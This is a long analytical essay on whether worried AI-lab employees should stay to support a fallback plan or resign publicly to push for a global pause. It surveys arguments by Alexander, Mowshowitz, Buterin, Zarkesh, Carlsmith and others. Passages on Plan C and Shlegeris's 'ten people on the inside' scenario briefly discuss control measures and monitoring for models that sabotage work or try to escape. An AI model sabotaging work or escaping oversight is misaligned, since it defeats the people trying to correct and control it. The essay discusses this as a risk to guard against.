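Under antitrust law, a researcher can usually discuss a published safety method with a friend at another lab. But if two research directors agree over dinner on when their companies will start training, they may have created evidence of an illegal agreement, however worried they both are. Different rules apply to workers acting together over their own jobs. Antitrust law also gives broad protection to people and companies that jointly ask the government for a law, so the request in the July staff letter carries much less legal risk than a private pact between labs would.

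## The case for staying in the labs

Most people who urge safety-minded employees to stay would also welcome a pause. They disagree with campaigners about what those employees should do before anyone has agreed to one. "Against SURA", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes the case for staying. He posted it around the end of October 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the strategy he opposes.

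Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Alexander's essay, quotes its definition of SURA. As Alexander describes them, SURA's supporters think a company worried about alignment must stop building frontier AI even if it expects its rivals to carry on. They also think worried employees should quit, whether they work on safety or capabilities and even if their company is better than its competitors, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI development even if others, such as China, keep going. Alexander complains that this comes "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

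Alexander does want the race to stop. In March 2026, protesters planned to ask several labs to commit to a mutual pause, in which each company would stop if all the others did. In *Open Thread 424* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he called this a reasonable request. But he thought the companies were so unlikely to agree that the protest would be more useful for raising awareness than as a plan.

### Plan A and Plan C

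Alexander sorts strategies into two groups. Plan A covers everything that aims at a global pause, including both the verified slowdown that the AI Futures Project calls Plan A and the complete halt it calls Plan S. Plan C covers everything else, where companies keep racing and the ones that take alignment most seriously try to get everyone through safely.

His argument for staying runs roughly as follows:

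1. A global pause is the best outcome, and people should work for it.
2. It probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of surviving lies in futures without one.
3. In those futures, a great deal depends on whether the leading companies care about alignment, have time to work on it before less careful rivals catch up, and employ people who can use that time.
4. If careful companies stop alone and careful employees resign, less careful ones take the lead and the fallback is lost.
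5. Leaving therefore makes sense only for someone with a strong reason to discount the fallback, or to think that resignations make a global pause much more likely.

Alexander accepts that someone could have such a reason if they believed that alignment is nearly hopeless in a race, that building superintelligence in these conditions is wrong whatever the consequences, or that racing wastes valuable time. He doubts that resignations help even Plan A.

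The two plans mostly call for different work. A global pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and verification technology, while the fallback needs companies whose leaders and staff care about alignment. One movement can do both, and Alexander regards that as the traditional strategy. The plans conflict when an action helps one and damages the other, as he thinks mass resignation would. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's best point is that the pause will probably fail, but he doubts that a few more departures would harm the fallback.

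A simple calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Let q be the chance of a global pause, a the chance of a good outcome if there is one, and c the chance of a good outcome if there isn't. The overall chance of a good outcome is

qa + (1 − q)c

Suppose a wave of public resignations raises q by Δ and lowers c by δ. The resignations do more good than harm if

Δ(a − c) > (1 − q − Δ)δ

Suppose q is 10%, a is 95% and c is 70%. Resignations that made a pause one percentage point more likely would be worthwhile if they lowered the fallback's chance of success by less than about 0.28 points. If the fallback had only a 30% chance of working, the limit would be about 0.73 points. People who are pessimistic about alignment in a race should therefore be more willing to leave, even if they agree with Alexander about how much resignations achieve. The calculation leaves out the moral objection, which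 doesn't depend on the odds.

### When the fallback company would stop

Plan C includes a late pause. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, breaks the plan into four stages in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The careful companies first widen their lead over the others as much as they can. When AI is about to become superintelligent in a truly dangerous way, they agree to pause, or the front-runner pauses alone if only one careful company is left. They then put all their effort into making one system as safe as possible. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

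This is close to the late pause that Bostrom found relatively attractive. How long it can last depends on rivals. If they are six months behind at their current speed and then automate enough research to move twice as fast, the pause can last only three months. If a rival stole the model's weights, the pause could end at once.

Buterin objects that the plan amounts to an openly aggressive race for dominance, because in both cases people who believe they are the good side accelerate. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply at length. His first choice is for governments and everyone else to agree on a mutual pause. If they don't, he wants the companies most worried about alignment to arrange one among themselves. He accepts that they might fail, but denies that the next step should be to press the better side to surrender, which he compares to asking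 soldiers to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil.

Ben Pace prefers a comparison in which drug cartels plan to overthrow a government, and a second militia plans to overthrow it first and restore democracy afterwards. He asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should then reward the militia. Whether Alexander's comparison or Pace's fits better depends on whether a careful lab's victory would be reasonably safe or the lab would itself endanger everyone. That depends on how likely the lab is to solve alignment in the time it has.

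In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander gave "a really good Plan C+" a better than 90% chance of working. He put the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, and reasoned that the risk would be a little under half that with a really good version of the plan, which would be much better than what he expects in practice. The 90% is therefore not his forecast for the present race. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, thought it wild to expect one company to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months.

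Plan C relies on imperfect methods to keep AI systems under control until those systems can do most of the alignment research themselves. Mowshowitz thinks this could work, but sees several ways it could fail. The methods might not be good enough, and the labs might carry out even a workable plan badly, judging by their present conduct. People could also solve alignment and still use the resulting systems in ways that end in disaster. In an earlier post, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, and that otherwise the outlook is grim for everyone.

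The plan is also vague about when to stop. It sets the point at "about to be superintelligent" rather than at a specific test result, so executives would have to judge when they had reached it, with a rival close behind. OpenAI's rules at least list some warning signs, while Anthropic has dropped its commitment to stop even if its rivals don't. Two careful companies that agreed to pause at that stage could also face an antitrust suit. Anyone relying on Plan C would need an agreed trigger and legal protection before then.

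### A critic's version of Anthropic's plan

The LessWrong writer CA23 thinks Anthropic is already following a strategy of this kind. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behaviour that it is racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control. Anthropic would then pause and use its lead to do alignment research, before completing the intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in ability through recursive self-improvement) and attempting a "pivotal act". A pivotal act is a single action that permanently changes the strategic situation, for example by preventing anyone else from building dangerous AI.

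CA23 puts the stopping point slightly earlier than Buterin does, at the limit of control instead of the edge of superintelligence. Either way, the company would have to know where the limit is before crossing it. The last stage is also more aggressive, and an employee who would gladly help with the pause might be horrified by the pivotal act. Anyone who stays because of Plan C should therefore ask the company's leaders what they plan to do when the pause ends.

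Before criticising the strategy, CA23 gives six points in its favour. Lasting safety is very hard to achieve, and this is one of the few complete plans for achieving it. The strategy might be the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible. People today are not especially moral, which might justify a company like Anthropic in gaining power. Anthropic's models are also less misaligned in ordinary use than OpenAI's, its commercial success gives it political influence, and it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The point about negligible misalignment gives little reason to support the strategy to an employee who wants a pause because they fear misalignment. The last two points are stronger, since a company can influence lawmakers and rivals before it reaches the critical point.

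CA23's first objection is that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month to use. In a month, staff could run more tests and fix known faults, but they could hardly develop and properly check a new alignment method. If CA23 is right about the lead, the case for staying has to rest mainly on what employees can do before Anthropic uses it, including helping to bring about a longer pause with other companies.

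### What employees could do for a pause by staying

Safety staff inside the labs can gather evidence for the decision to stop, because labs test and use models internally before anyone outside sees them. Under Plan C, the model that should trigger the pause might never reach the public, but safety staff can test it and compare the results with those from several earlier generations. A researcher who resigns keeps their general expertise but loses access to new models, and their knowledge of the company's systems may be out of date within months.

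A chief executive deciding whether to stop an expensive training run will probably listen first to people who understand it and have been right before. The Google DeepMind researcher in the 2025 debate feared losing this influence if he publicly supported a ban. But employees can spend years protecting their influence without using it. They can test it earlier by asking for smaller sacrifices, such as a delayed release or more computing power for safety work. If executives refuse those, they are unlikely to accept a halt.

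A current employee can warn an evaluator or a regulator about last week's experiment while there is still time to act on the result. Former employees can speak more freely, but usually about older events. The strength of this reason for staying depends on the channels available for such warnings. An employee who would face dismissal for using them, or who would never use them in practice, should give this reason little weight.

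If executives decide to halt capability research, they need staff to carry out the decision. Someone has to work out which training jobs to cancel, which small experiments count as capability research, how to protect the existing models, and what useful work to give the people affected. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a plan in which one lab stops capability research on its own terms, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if others don't follow. He criticises Alexander for arguing against a weaker version. Irving's plan depends on staff who are willing to carry it out, so an employee can support a unilateral pause without concluding that everyone should resign.

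These reasons apply much more to some jobs than to others. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour might contribute to a pause in all four ways. An engineer who mainly makes training faster contributes to the race every day, and helps with a pause only if they use their position to argue for one or are ready to help carry it out. Alexander objects to SURA partly because it asks both of them to quit. The difference between their jobs also weakens any general argument for staying.

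### Joining a company whose work you fear

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written for years about the dangers of AI, left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to work at Anthropic, a frontier lab. He had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and came to lead its team studying how soon transformative AI might arrive and what could go wrong. His own reports examined AI systems that seek power or deceive the people training them. He announced the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). His new job was to help design Claude's character and its "constitution", the document that describes how the model should behave. He had shown the announcement to both organisations' communications staff, but said he was speaking only for himself.

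Carlsmith grants much of the case against Anthropic, his new employer. He thinks AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and he doesn't exempt Anthropic from responsibility for that risk. He also thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a danger on everyone, and that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

A person can believe all this and still think the job is worth doing. Anthropic will train Claude whether or not the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joins, and decisions about the model's character may affect what it does once people give it more power. Only a company that trains a frontier model can offer that work. This argument requires only that Carlsmith do the job better than whoever would otherwise have done it, not that Anthropic be good for the world overall.

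The argument is weaker if training can't reliably give a model the character its designers want. Then a carefully written constitution might produce a model that behaves well in tests and gives people false confidence. A respected critic who joins the company may also make its work look more acceptable. Carlsmith reduced that second risk by stating his objections publicly when he joined, much as the pro-ban book's author had asked lab researchers to do. His job is a clear example of reducing risk from inside a lab, but it does little directly to bring about a pause.

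### Ten people in a careless company

Alexander's argument mainly concerns companies that take alignment seriously. In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, considered a much worse case that he called "ten people on the inside". In this scenario, a company is rushing to build dangerous AI, and its leaders care little about misalignment. About ten employees are worried. They can use perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and can introduce safety measures as long as these don't make anyone else's work harder.

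Ten safety-minded employees at a lab could monitor how the company uses its models internally, looking for signs that a model was sabotaging work or trying to escape. They could also use the models for safety research, or train one to give better forecasts and advice. This wouldn't give them the power to stop a training run, but they might catch a model behaving dangerously, which could persuade executives or outsiders to stop the run.

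Other safety researchers thought Shlegeris was too optimistic. If the company had 1,000 researchers, ten of them would be 1%. One critic guessed that those ten would get only 0.3% of the computing power because the company would value their work less, though he thought they could still do useful research with that. Another pointed out that 3% would be an enormous budget for a careless company to give to people working on a problem it didn't care about.

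The condition about other people's work is harder to meet. The first critic argued that almost every useful safety measure makes someone's job harder, because a frontier lab runs complicated systems that engineers don't want to disturb. He made a partial exception for checking records of internal model use afterwards, which he thought would make some people's work harder, but probably not by much. If he is right, ten people might discover a dangerous action after it happened but would struggle to prevent it. They would also need unusual political skill, which ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't have.

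Shlegeris usually advises worried staff not to leave a company that has very few safety researchers, though he says this depends on their skills. He doesn't apply the advice to Anthropic, where one more person adds less because many would already try to put reasonable safety measures in place. This is compatible with Alexander's fallback, which depends on keeping careful people in the careful companies. It could be disastrous for a careful company to lose all its safety staff, even if one additional person would do more good elsewhere.

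Staying can be very hard on that person. In Shlegeris's experience, most people who left labs over a lack of caution did so mainly because the work was very unpleasant and they expected to do better research elsewhere, and few left in protest. A strategy that depends on someone staying for years in a hostile workplace has to allow for the chance that they will become ineffective or give up.

### Does staying ahead defeat the purpose?

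Shaya Zarkesh disputes the third step of Alexander's argument, the need for a careful company with a lead. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team, then quit in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he accepts that the company's leaders and staff sincerely want to do good. He thinks their sincerity is part of the problem, because if they believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to act well, they can justify almost any compromise that keeps it ahead.

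Zarkesh describes a gradual change in Anthropic's aims. At first the company was unsure whether to do capability research at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it saw progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also gives examples of safety policies that Anthropic gave up because of competition. It decided to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company does not keep business customers' data, but then reversed the decision. It also removed its promise to pause under certain conditions even if other companies did not.

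Zarkesh believes Anthropic sped up the race in three ways: it advanced the frontier itself, pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on Claude's answers (a technique called distillation). He was close enough to the research to be a good witness to how colleagues justified their decisions, but he is less able to show what OpenAI, Google and Chinese labs would have done without Anthropic. His letter gives no estimate of how much time the world lost.

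Zarkesh's second charge is that Anthropic justifies its speed by distrusting others, which gives it a reason to keep distrusting them. He says its hawkish views of OpenAI and China have held back cooperation at home and abroad. Employees have a similar personal incentive, because people who pride themselves on altruism find it very uncomfortable to think that their work may have done harm. He says he didn't appreciate how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left.

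OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores in November shows why distrust matters for a pause. Zarkesh calls it a "true olive branch", because labs guard this information closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He accepts that perplexity is a poor guide to harm and might favour OpenAI. Every pacing rule will have flaws like these. He worries that Anthropic's staff could raise reasonable objections to each rule without being able to tell whether they were protecting safety or the company's lead. If so, the belief behind Plan C makes a global pause and a pause among careful companies, Alexander's first two choices, harder to arrange.

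Zarkesh praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians and its recent decisions to admit outside evaluators, delay a major training run and move capability researchers to safety. He thinks the company is now in an extraordinary position to influence AI development, provided its staff question some of the beliefs that got it there. Much of his letter is therefore useful to people who intend to stay.

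Amodei gave a general defence of Anthropic's approach on 30 November, four days after Zarkesh's letter first appeared and one day after CA23's critique. He calls the approach a "race to the top". As Mowshowitz explains, this means showing that responsible practices are workable and using competition to spread them, not building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. For example, Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says other companies become much more interested in a practice after a few new employees have cited it.

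That is a believable way for a lab to improve its rivals' behaviour, and it gives staff some influence every time they change jobs. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to join. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place, as Amodei admits. The recruitment argument therefore supports having a careful company near the frontier, but gives much less reason to think it has to be in front.

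Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. According to TechTrenches, he wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. This is some evidence against Zarkesh's picture of a company that will hardly ever risk falling behind. But delaying a release is easier than stopping research, and a lab can keep using an unreleased model itself. Any lead that Anthropic gives up this way is also unavailable for the pause at the end of Plan C.

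Money now makes it harder for employees to judge these arguments, because wealth tied to their company's shares gives them a reason to find the case for staying convincing. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, and nearly all of its 5,300 staff are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic* (2026), a digest of press commentary. One writer it quotes expects the company to spend the proceeds on computing power to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals. Having a financial incentive to stay doesn't make the case for staying wrong, and employees who have already sold enough shares to live on may find it easier to speak up or leave.

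In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, who posts on LessWrong as So8res (2026), isn't sure whether it can be right for a company to build a technology that threatens everyone because it can do so more safely than its competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances*" that seem to force the choice.

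Employees can apply the same standard to themselves. Someone who stays to help bring about a pause could write down which events would make them resign and what they expect to achieve in the next year, such as an agreed stopping threshold or a public commitment to a mutual pause. They could give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in the industry and has no shares in the company. Zarkesh noticed his own motivated reasoning only after he had left, and a friend like that might notice an employee's sooner.

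## The case for leaving the labs in public

In his 2 November 2026 reply to Alexander, Mowshowitz says the obvious first answer is that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell everyone else to stop too. He accepts that a person could have a good enough reason to carry on, but puts the burden of proof on whoever does. He also thinks he and Alexander disagree less in practice than it seems. Both want a global pause, and few people on either side would give up every fallback.

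Supporters of quitting often mix three arguments. The moral argument is that helping to build frontier AI is wrong, whatever anyone else does. The causal argument is that publicly giving up a well-paid job persuades other people that the danger is real. The epistemic argument is that pay, colleagues and loyalty distort the judgement of people who stay, so they should distrust their reasons for staying.

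It helps to separate the moral, causal and epistemic arguments because they lead to different advice. Someone who accepts only the moral argument could leave quietly. Someone who accepts only the causal argument should ask who would listen, and might wait for a better moment. The epistemic argument is a reason to get advice from outsiders, but it doesn't show that the job is harmful.

### What people said when they left

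Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after about two years as a governance researcher. He had joined hoping the company would become more careful as it approached AGI, and left because he lost confidence that it would. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it, and he kept his shares.

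Jacob Coxon objected to the whole race, whereas Kokotajlo had lost trust in one company. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread on X on 8 September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quoted his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should decide in a company's internal chat. He argued that anyone who wants to shorten the time available for alignment should first be far more certain that no safer path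 exists.

Coxon urged his colleagues to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. An employee could do that without resigning. He was optimistic about pacing agreements between American labs after the Hugging Face hack, but less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

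Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, was most worried about secrecy. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that a lab could lose control of its systems, or go through an intelligence explosion, without the public ever finding out. He thinks engineers could build the tools to hold AI progress at today's pace, but that political will and legal protection for companies that agree to restrain themselves are missing. He doubts that the will can appear while outsiders can't see what is happening at the frontier. He asked the public to demand more disclosure about the speed of progress, stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, and independent checks against minimum standards.

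Robert O'Callahan gave the simplest reason of the four when he left Google later in 2026. He had enjoyed the job and loved the people, but his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already moving too fast. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes his statement. His case is the purest example of the moral argument because he objected to what his own work would do, and didn't accuse Google of bad faith or breaking a promise.

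### Leaving for an evaluator

Benton was moving to METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face hack. The moral argument applies to his choice much as it does to Coxon's, since both stopped working for a company that builds frontier models. Their choices differ more on the causal argument, because a protest has most of its effect in the days when people are paying attention, while an evaluator can go on finding things out for years. Benton hopes his work will prove that independent checks are possible, which would make it harder for companies to say that nobody could check them.

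His move also weakens part of the case for staying, because a researcher who goes to METR may still see new models, possibly from several companies. The lab would lose a careful person, but that person would still be working on the same problem.

This route has its own drawbacks. METR depends on the labs for access, so its staff have a reason to stay on good terms with them, whereas a protester who doesn't need access can criticize them more harshly. A lab could also cite METR's visits as proof that it was behaving well. Evaluators have few jobs for people whose main skill is training models faster, so a capability engineer who accepts the moral argument may have to leave without an equivalent job.

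### The moral argument

A deontological moral view treats some acts as wrong even when they would lead to better results. On such a view, nobody may help impose a serious risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it, even if a rival would do the same. Carlsmith accepted much of this premise but joined Anthropic.

Mowshowitz isn't a deontologist, but he says racing to superintelligence under present conditions looks "rather deontologically evil" to him. He thinks a cost-benefit analysis can sometimes justify being slightly evil, provided people admit they are doing it. He therefore has a strong presumption against the work, but a good enough reason could outweigh it.

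Alexander compared working at a lab with using its products. A subscriber also helps to pay for the next training run, so if every kind of contribution were wrong, many of the labs' critics would be doing wrong too. Mowshowitz was appalled by this. He sees a vast difference between building the technology and one customer's economic effect, and he thinks the comparison repeats the old excuse that someone else will do the evil thing anyway. He is right about the difference in scale, but the comparison shows that the moral argument needs a limit. A plausible limit would depend on how much a person contributes and whether they mean to advance the technology. By that standard, O'Callahan's chip design would be clearly unacceptable and a chatbot subscription clearly acceptable.

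One employee's share of the harm from a lab can be large even if their part in the work seems small. Suppose a lab with 5,300 staff, the size of Anthropic, adds two percentage points to the chance of human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that is 160 million expected deaths, or about 30,000 per employee. The share varies widely between jobs, but few people would call 30,000 deaths negligible. The same arithmetic can favour staying, because a safety researcher who lowered the chance of extinction by 0.02 percentage points would save 1.6 million lives in expectation. Someone who judges acts by their results therefore has to work out whether their own job raises or lowers the risk. A strict deontologist would not accept that saving some lives excuses risking others.

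### Racing because you trust your own side

Vitalik Buterin objects to the rule behind staying at a lab to keep a careful company ahead. His essay of 28 November uses Alexander's earlier writing against him. In the 2010s Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, unlike violence, which works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks Plan C, Alexander's fallback, is the opposite of what Alexander believed then, because more chips and faster research would help a careless lab as much as a careful one.

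Buterin also appeals to a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every lab that considers itself the most responsible tries to stay ahead, the result is the present race. He suggests that when two sides are each sure they are right, as in a religious war, both may have a point, and showing no mercy then leads to ruin. He blames a change in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI community, which he thinks once tried to build large coalitions and now relies on small ones. He says he has only medium confidence in all of this.

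Alexander answered on X that he would seek a mutual pause first, but would not press the better side to give up if bargaining failed. This rule seems to pass Buterin's test, because there would be a mutual pause if everyone sincerely followed it. But in practice, a lab that profits from racing can declare too early that bargaining has failed. Zarkesh's account of how Anthropic's distrust of others held back cooperation suggests that this is a real danger.

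Alexander offered three comparisons besides the Ukrainian army. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and doesn't want their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but would not ask one to disarm while its enemies stayed armed. And he hates Twitter but stays on it, because if good people left, bad ones would dominate the public square. He admitted that none of these comparisons was perfect.

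In his post of 3 December, Pace changed the comparisons so that the better side's project could also kill everyone. In the nuclear case, one country is secretly building enough weapons to threaten human extinction and seize power, and another races to be able to make the same threat first. In the Twitter case, a new social network is killing its users, and a rival builds an equally deadly one, planning to make it safe once everybody has joined. In his last example, which is the closest to an insider's position, an AI safety company switches to building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and its own staff are more upstanding and "slightly smarter about safety". Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

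Each set of comparisons implies a different level of risk. Pace's doomsday device is sure to be a disaster, while the Democratic or Ukrainian victory in Alexander's examples doesn't threaten humanity. Alexander's own estimate of 25% fits neither. Someone who puts the risk at 90% will find Pace's examples natural, and someone who puts it at 1% will prefer Alexander's. For people in between, the comparisons do little to settle the matter, unless they think even a 25% chance of killing everyone is too high for any company to impose.

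Most of Alexander's examples also describe a whole side giving up, whereas an insider decides only for themselves. One donor who stops giving to the Democrats does not cause the Republicans to win. Mowshowitz relies on this difference. He grants that an extreme version of the "stop unilaterally" strategy could damage the fallback, but he expects, without being sure, that more moderate versions would help on balance.

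### Why a costly exit might persuade people

Lab executives often say that AI could be catastrophic, and listeners often suspect marketing. A resignation is harder to dismiss, because people rarely give up a very well-paid job for beliefs they don't hold. This can be put as a simple calculation. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the event = odds before × P(event if sincere) / P(event if insincere)

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that a worried researcher is sincere. If 60% of sincere researchers would issue a warning, and so would 30% of insincere ones, a warning doubles the odds and raises the senator's estimate to 67%. If 5% of sincere researchers would resign over the danger and only 0.5% of insincere ones would claim to, a resignation multiplies the odds by ten and raises the estimate to 91%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a resignation, which is rarer and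 requires more sacrifice, can be more persuasive than a warning.

Leaving in public works only if the person gives up something real. Someone who has already sold millions of dollars' worth of shares gives up less than Kokotajlo was prepared to lose, and someone who keeps their shares still profits if the company does well. Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, which makes it harder to accuse him of wanting to leave in protest and still profit. The reason for leaving also has to be clear. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left earlier in 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". As Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted, he didn't specify why he was leaving, so a legislator could learn little from the letter about what Anthropic should change.

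Even someone who gives up a great deal to resign shows only that they are sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. The public can also draw conclusions from everyone who stayed. If all 5,300 people at Anthropic were worried and 5% of worried people resigned, 265 would have resigned. A sceptic who hears of only a handful of resignations might decide that the remaining staff see no problem.

Two people who had not left answered that sceptic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's thread that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Both posts, which Nolan reported, made Coxon's warning much more credible. They also show that senior staff can warn the public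 and keep their jobs, which is a point in favour of staying. But Coxon's resignation may have prompted them to speak, as it did Benton, who had planned to explain his own departure later.

Mowshowitz thinks public resignations obviously raise awareness. Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which is good evidence that a resignation can raise awareness but weaker evidence that the next one will. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google that year so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Lichtenberg thought Coxon's warning stood out because of its reach and the political moment. A researcher thinking of resigning should therefore expect much less attention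 than Coxon received, unless another large incident has just happened.

Some supporters promise far too much. The online post *Safety conscious researchers should leave Anthropic* predicted "exclusively positive effects". It also predicted with high confidence that governments would act decisively if researchers publicly quit and put the chance of doom above 10%. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's figure came close to meeting that condition. Politicians gave the issue far more attention afterwards, but by early December Congress had passed no law limiting frontier training.

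Public exits may also put pressure on the employer directly. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that the labs fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, because this would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. He wants more employees to object loudly inside the company, and sometimes to quit and speak up. A public exit might have this effect if it reached only a few hundred researchers choosing between job offers, rather than 100 million readers.

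### Pay, colleagues and loyalty

Companies usually hand out shares in stages over several years, so an employee nearly always has a financial reason to stay a few more months. Friends at work have also chosen to stay and would rather not hear that they were wrong. Most people also assume that they influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them, and some of them must be wrong. Someone who joined a lab to make it safer may end up thinking more like their colleagues, and may notice only after leaving, as Zarkesh did.

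People at the labs don't seem less worried than other researchers, as they probably would be if these pressures made them underestimate the danger. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure is at least as high, over a much shorter period. If the pressures do distort what staff believe, they more likely affect the belief that one's own presence makes things better. That belief is much harder to check, and employees need it to stay with a clear conscience.

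Staying can also distort what the public hears. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express much more fear in private. Mowshowitz describes a set of interviews about extinction risk with current and former lab employees, most of whom had already left. He attributes this to pressure on current staff not to discuss the subject, and says some lack permission to, especially at Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks show that this pressure does not stop all current staff from discussing it.

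The epistemic argument has two weaknesses. Leaving brings biases too, since a person who has given up a fortune has a strong motive to believe the sacrifice was necessary, and may now depend on the approval of people who agree. Supporters can also misuse the argument by treating anyone who stays as dishonest. A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post urging staff to quit, compared such appeals to telling Christians that they already know Christianity is false. These appeals irritate people and are often wrong about what the listener believes. An employee who has thought hard about the risk and puts it at 1% is not being dishonest, even if that figure is far too low.

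### Three hard cases

The moral argument looks weakest for an alignment researcher who never works on making models more capable, because the researcher seems to reduce the danger rather than add to it. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen answers that safety work and capabilities work are hard to separate. Methods for inspecting or aligning a model can make it a better product, and research into dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed this method partly for alignment, and it helped make ChatGPT a success.

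Ellen adds that managers can order a safety researcher to do other work, and that a respected safety team helps a lab recruit idealists and reassure politicians. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that even a job outside safety at a lab could be the best step for some people, though it also urges enormous care before joining one. The objections seem to apply to some alignment jobs much more than others. Most of them don't apply to a researcher who publishes methods that any developer can use, says openly what is wrong with the company and would refuse a transfer to product work, but they do apply to one whose results mainly make the next model easier to sell.

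A reckless replacement poses a different problem. One of Ellen's commenters argued that if careful people stay away, less skilled and less cautious people fill the jobs, and the whole company comes to care less about the danger. The commenter even favoured taking capability jobs, since engineers may see more of what a lab is doing and their warnings are harder to dismiss. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in chemical and biological weapons research, which he finds abhorrent. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams objected to the view that George should obviously accept, arguing that it ignores people's special responsibility for their own actions.

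Ellen answers that the decision is also a collective one. If a whole community stops recommending these jobs, it shows that the work is not respectable, and Ellen would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people" take them. Less talented staff would probably slow a lab's capability research, but they could be a disaster in a job that involves deciding whether a model is safe to use. How easily a lab can replace someone matters too. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Alexander himself calls good AI researchers "nearly irreplaceable". If he is right, a capability researcher can't easily excuse their work by saying that somebody else would do it just as well. Someone has a better excuse for staying if their objections have stopped a dangerous run and their likely successor wouldn't object at all. Mowshowitz's version of the moral argument allows for a reason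 that strong, though many more people will believe they have one than really do.

The last case is an employee who may know of a frightening test result but can't publish it because they promised confidentiality. Defenders of public exit can answer that this person can still leave, and can usually explain their views without revealing technical details. As another commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?* pointed out, no contract can force someone to keep working. The published accounts of Coxon's thread consist mostly of opinions about the race and descriptions of what colleagues believed.

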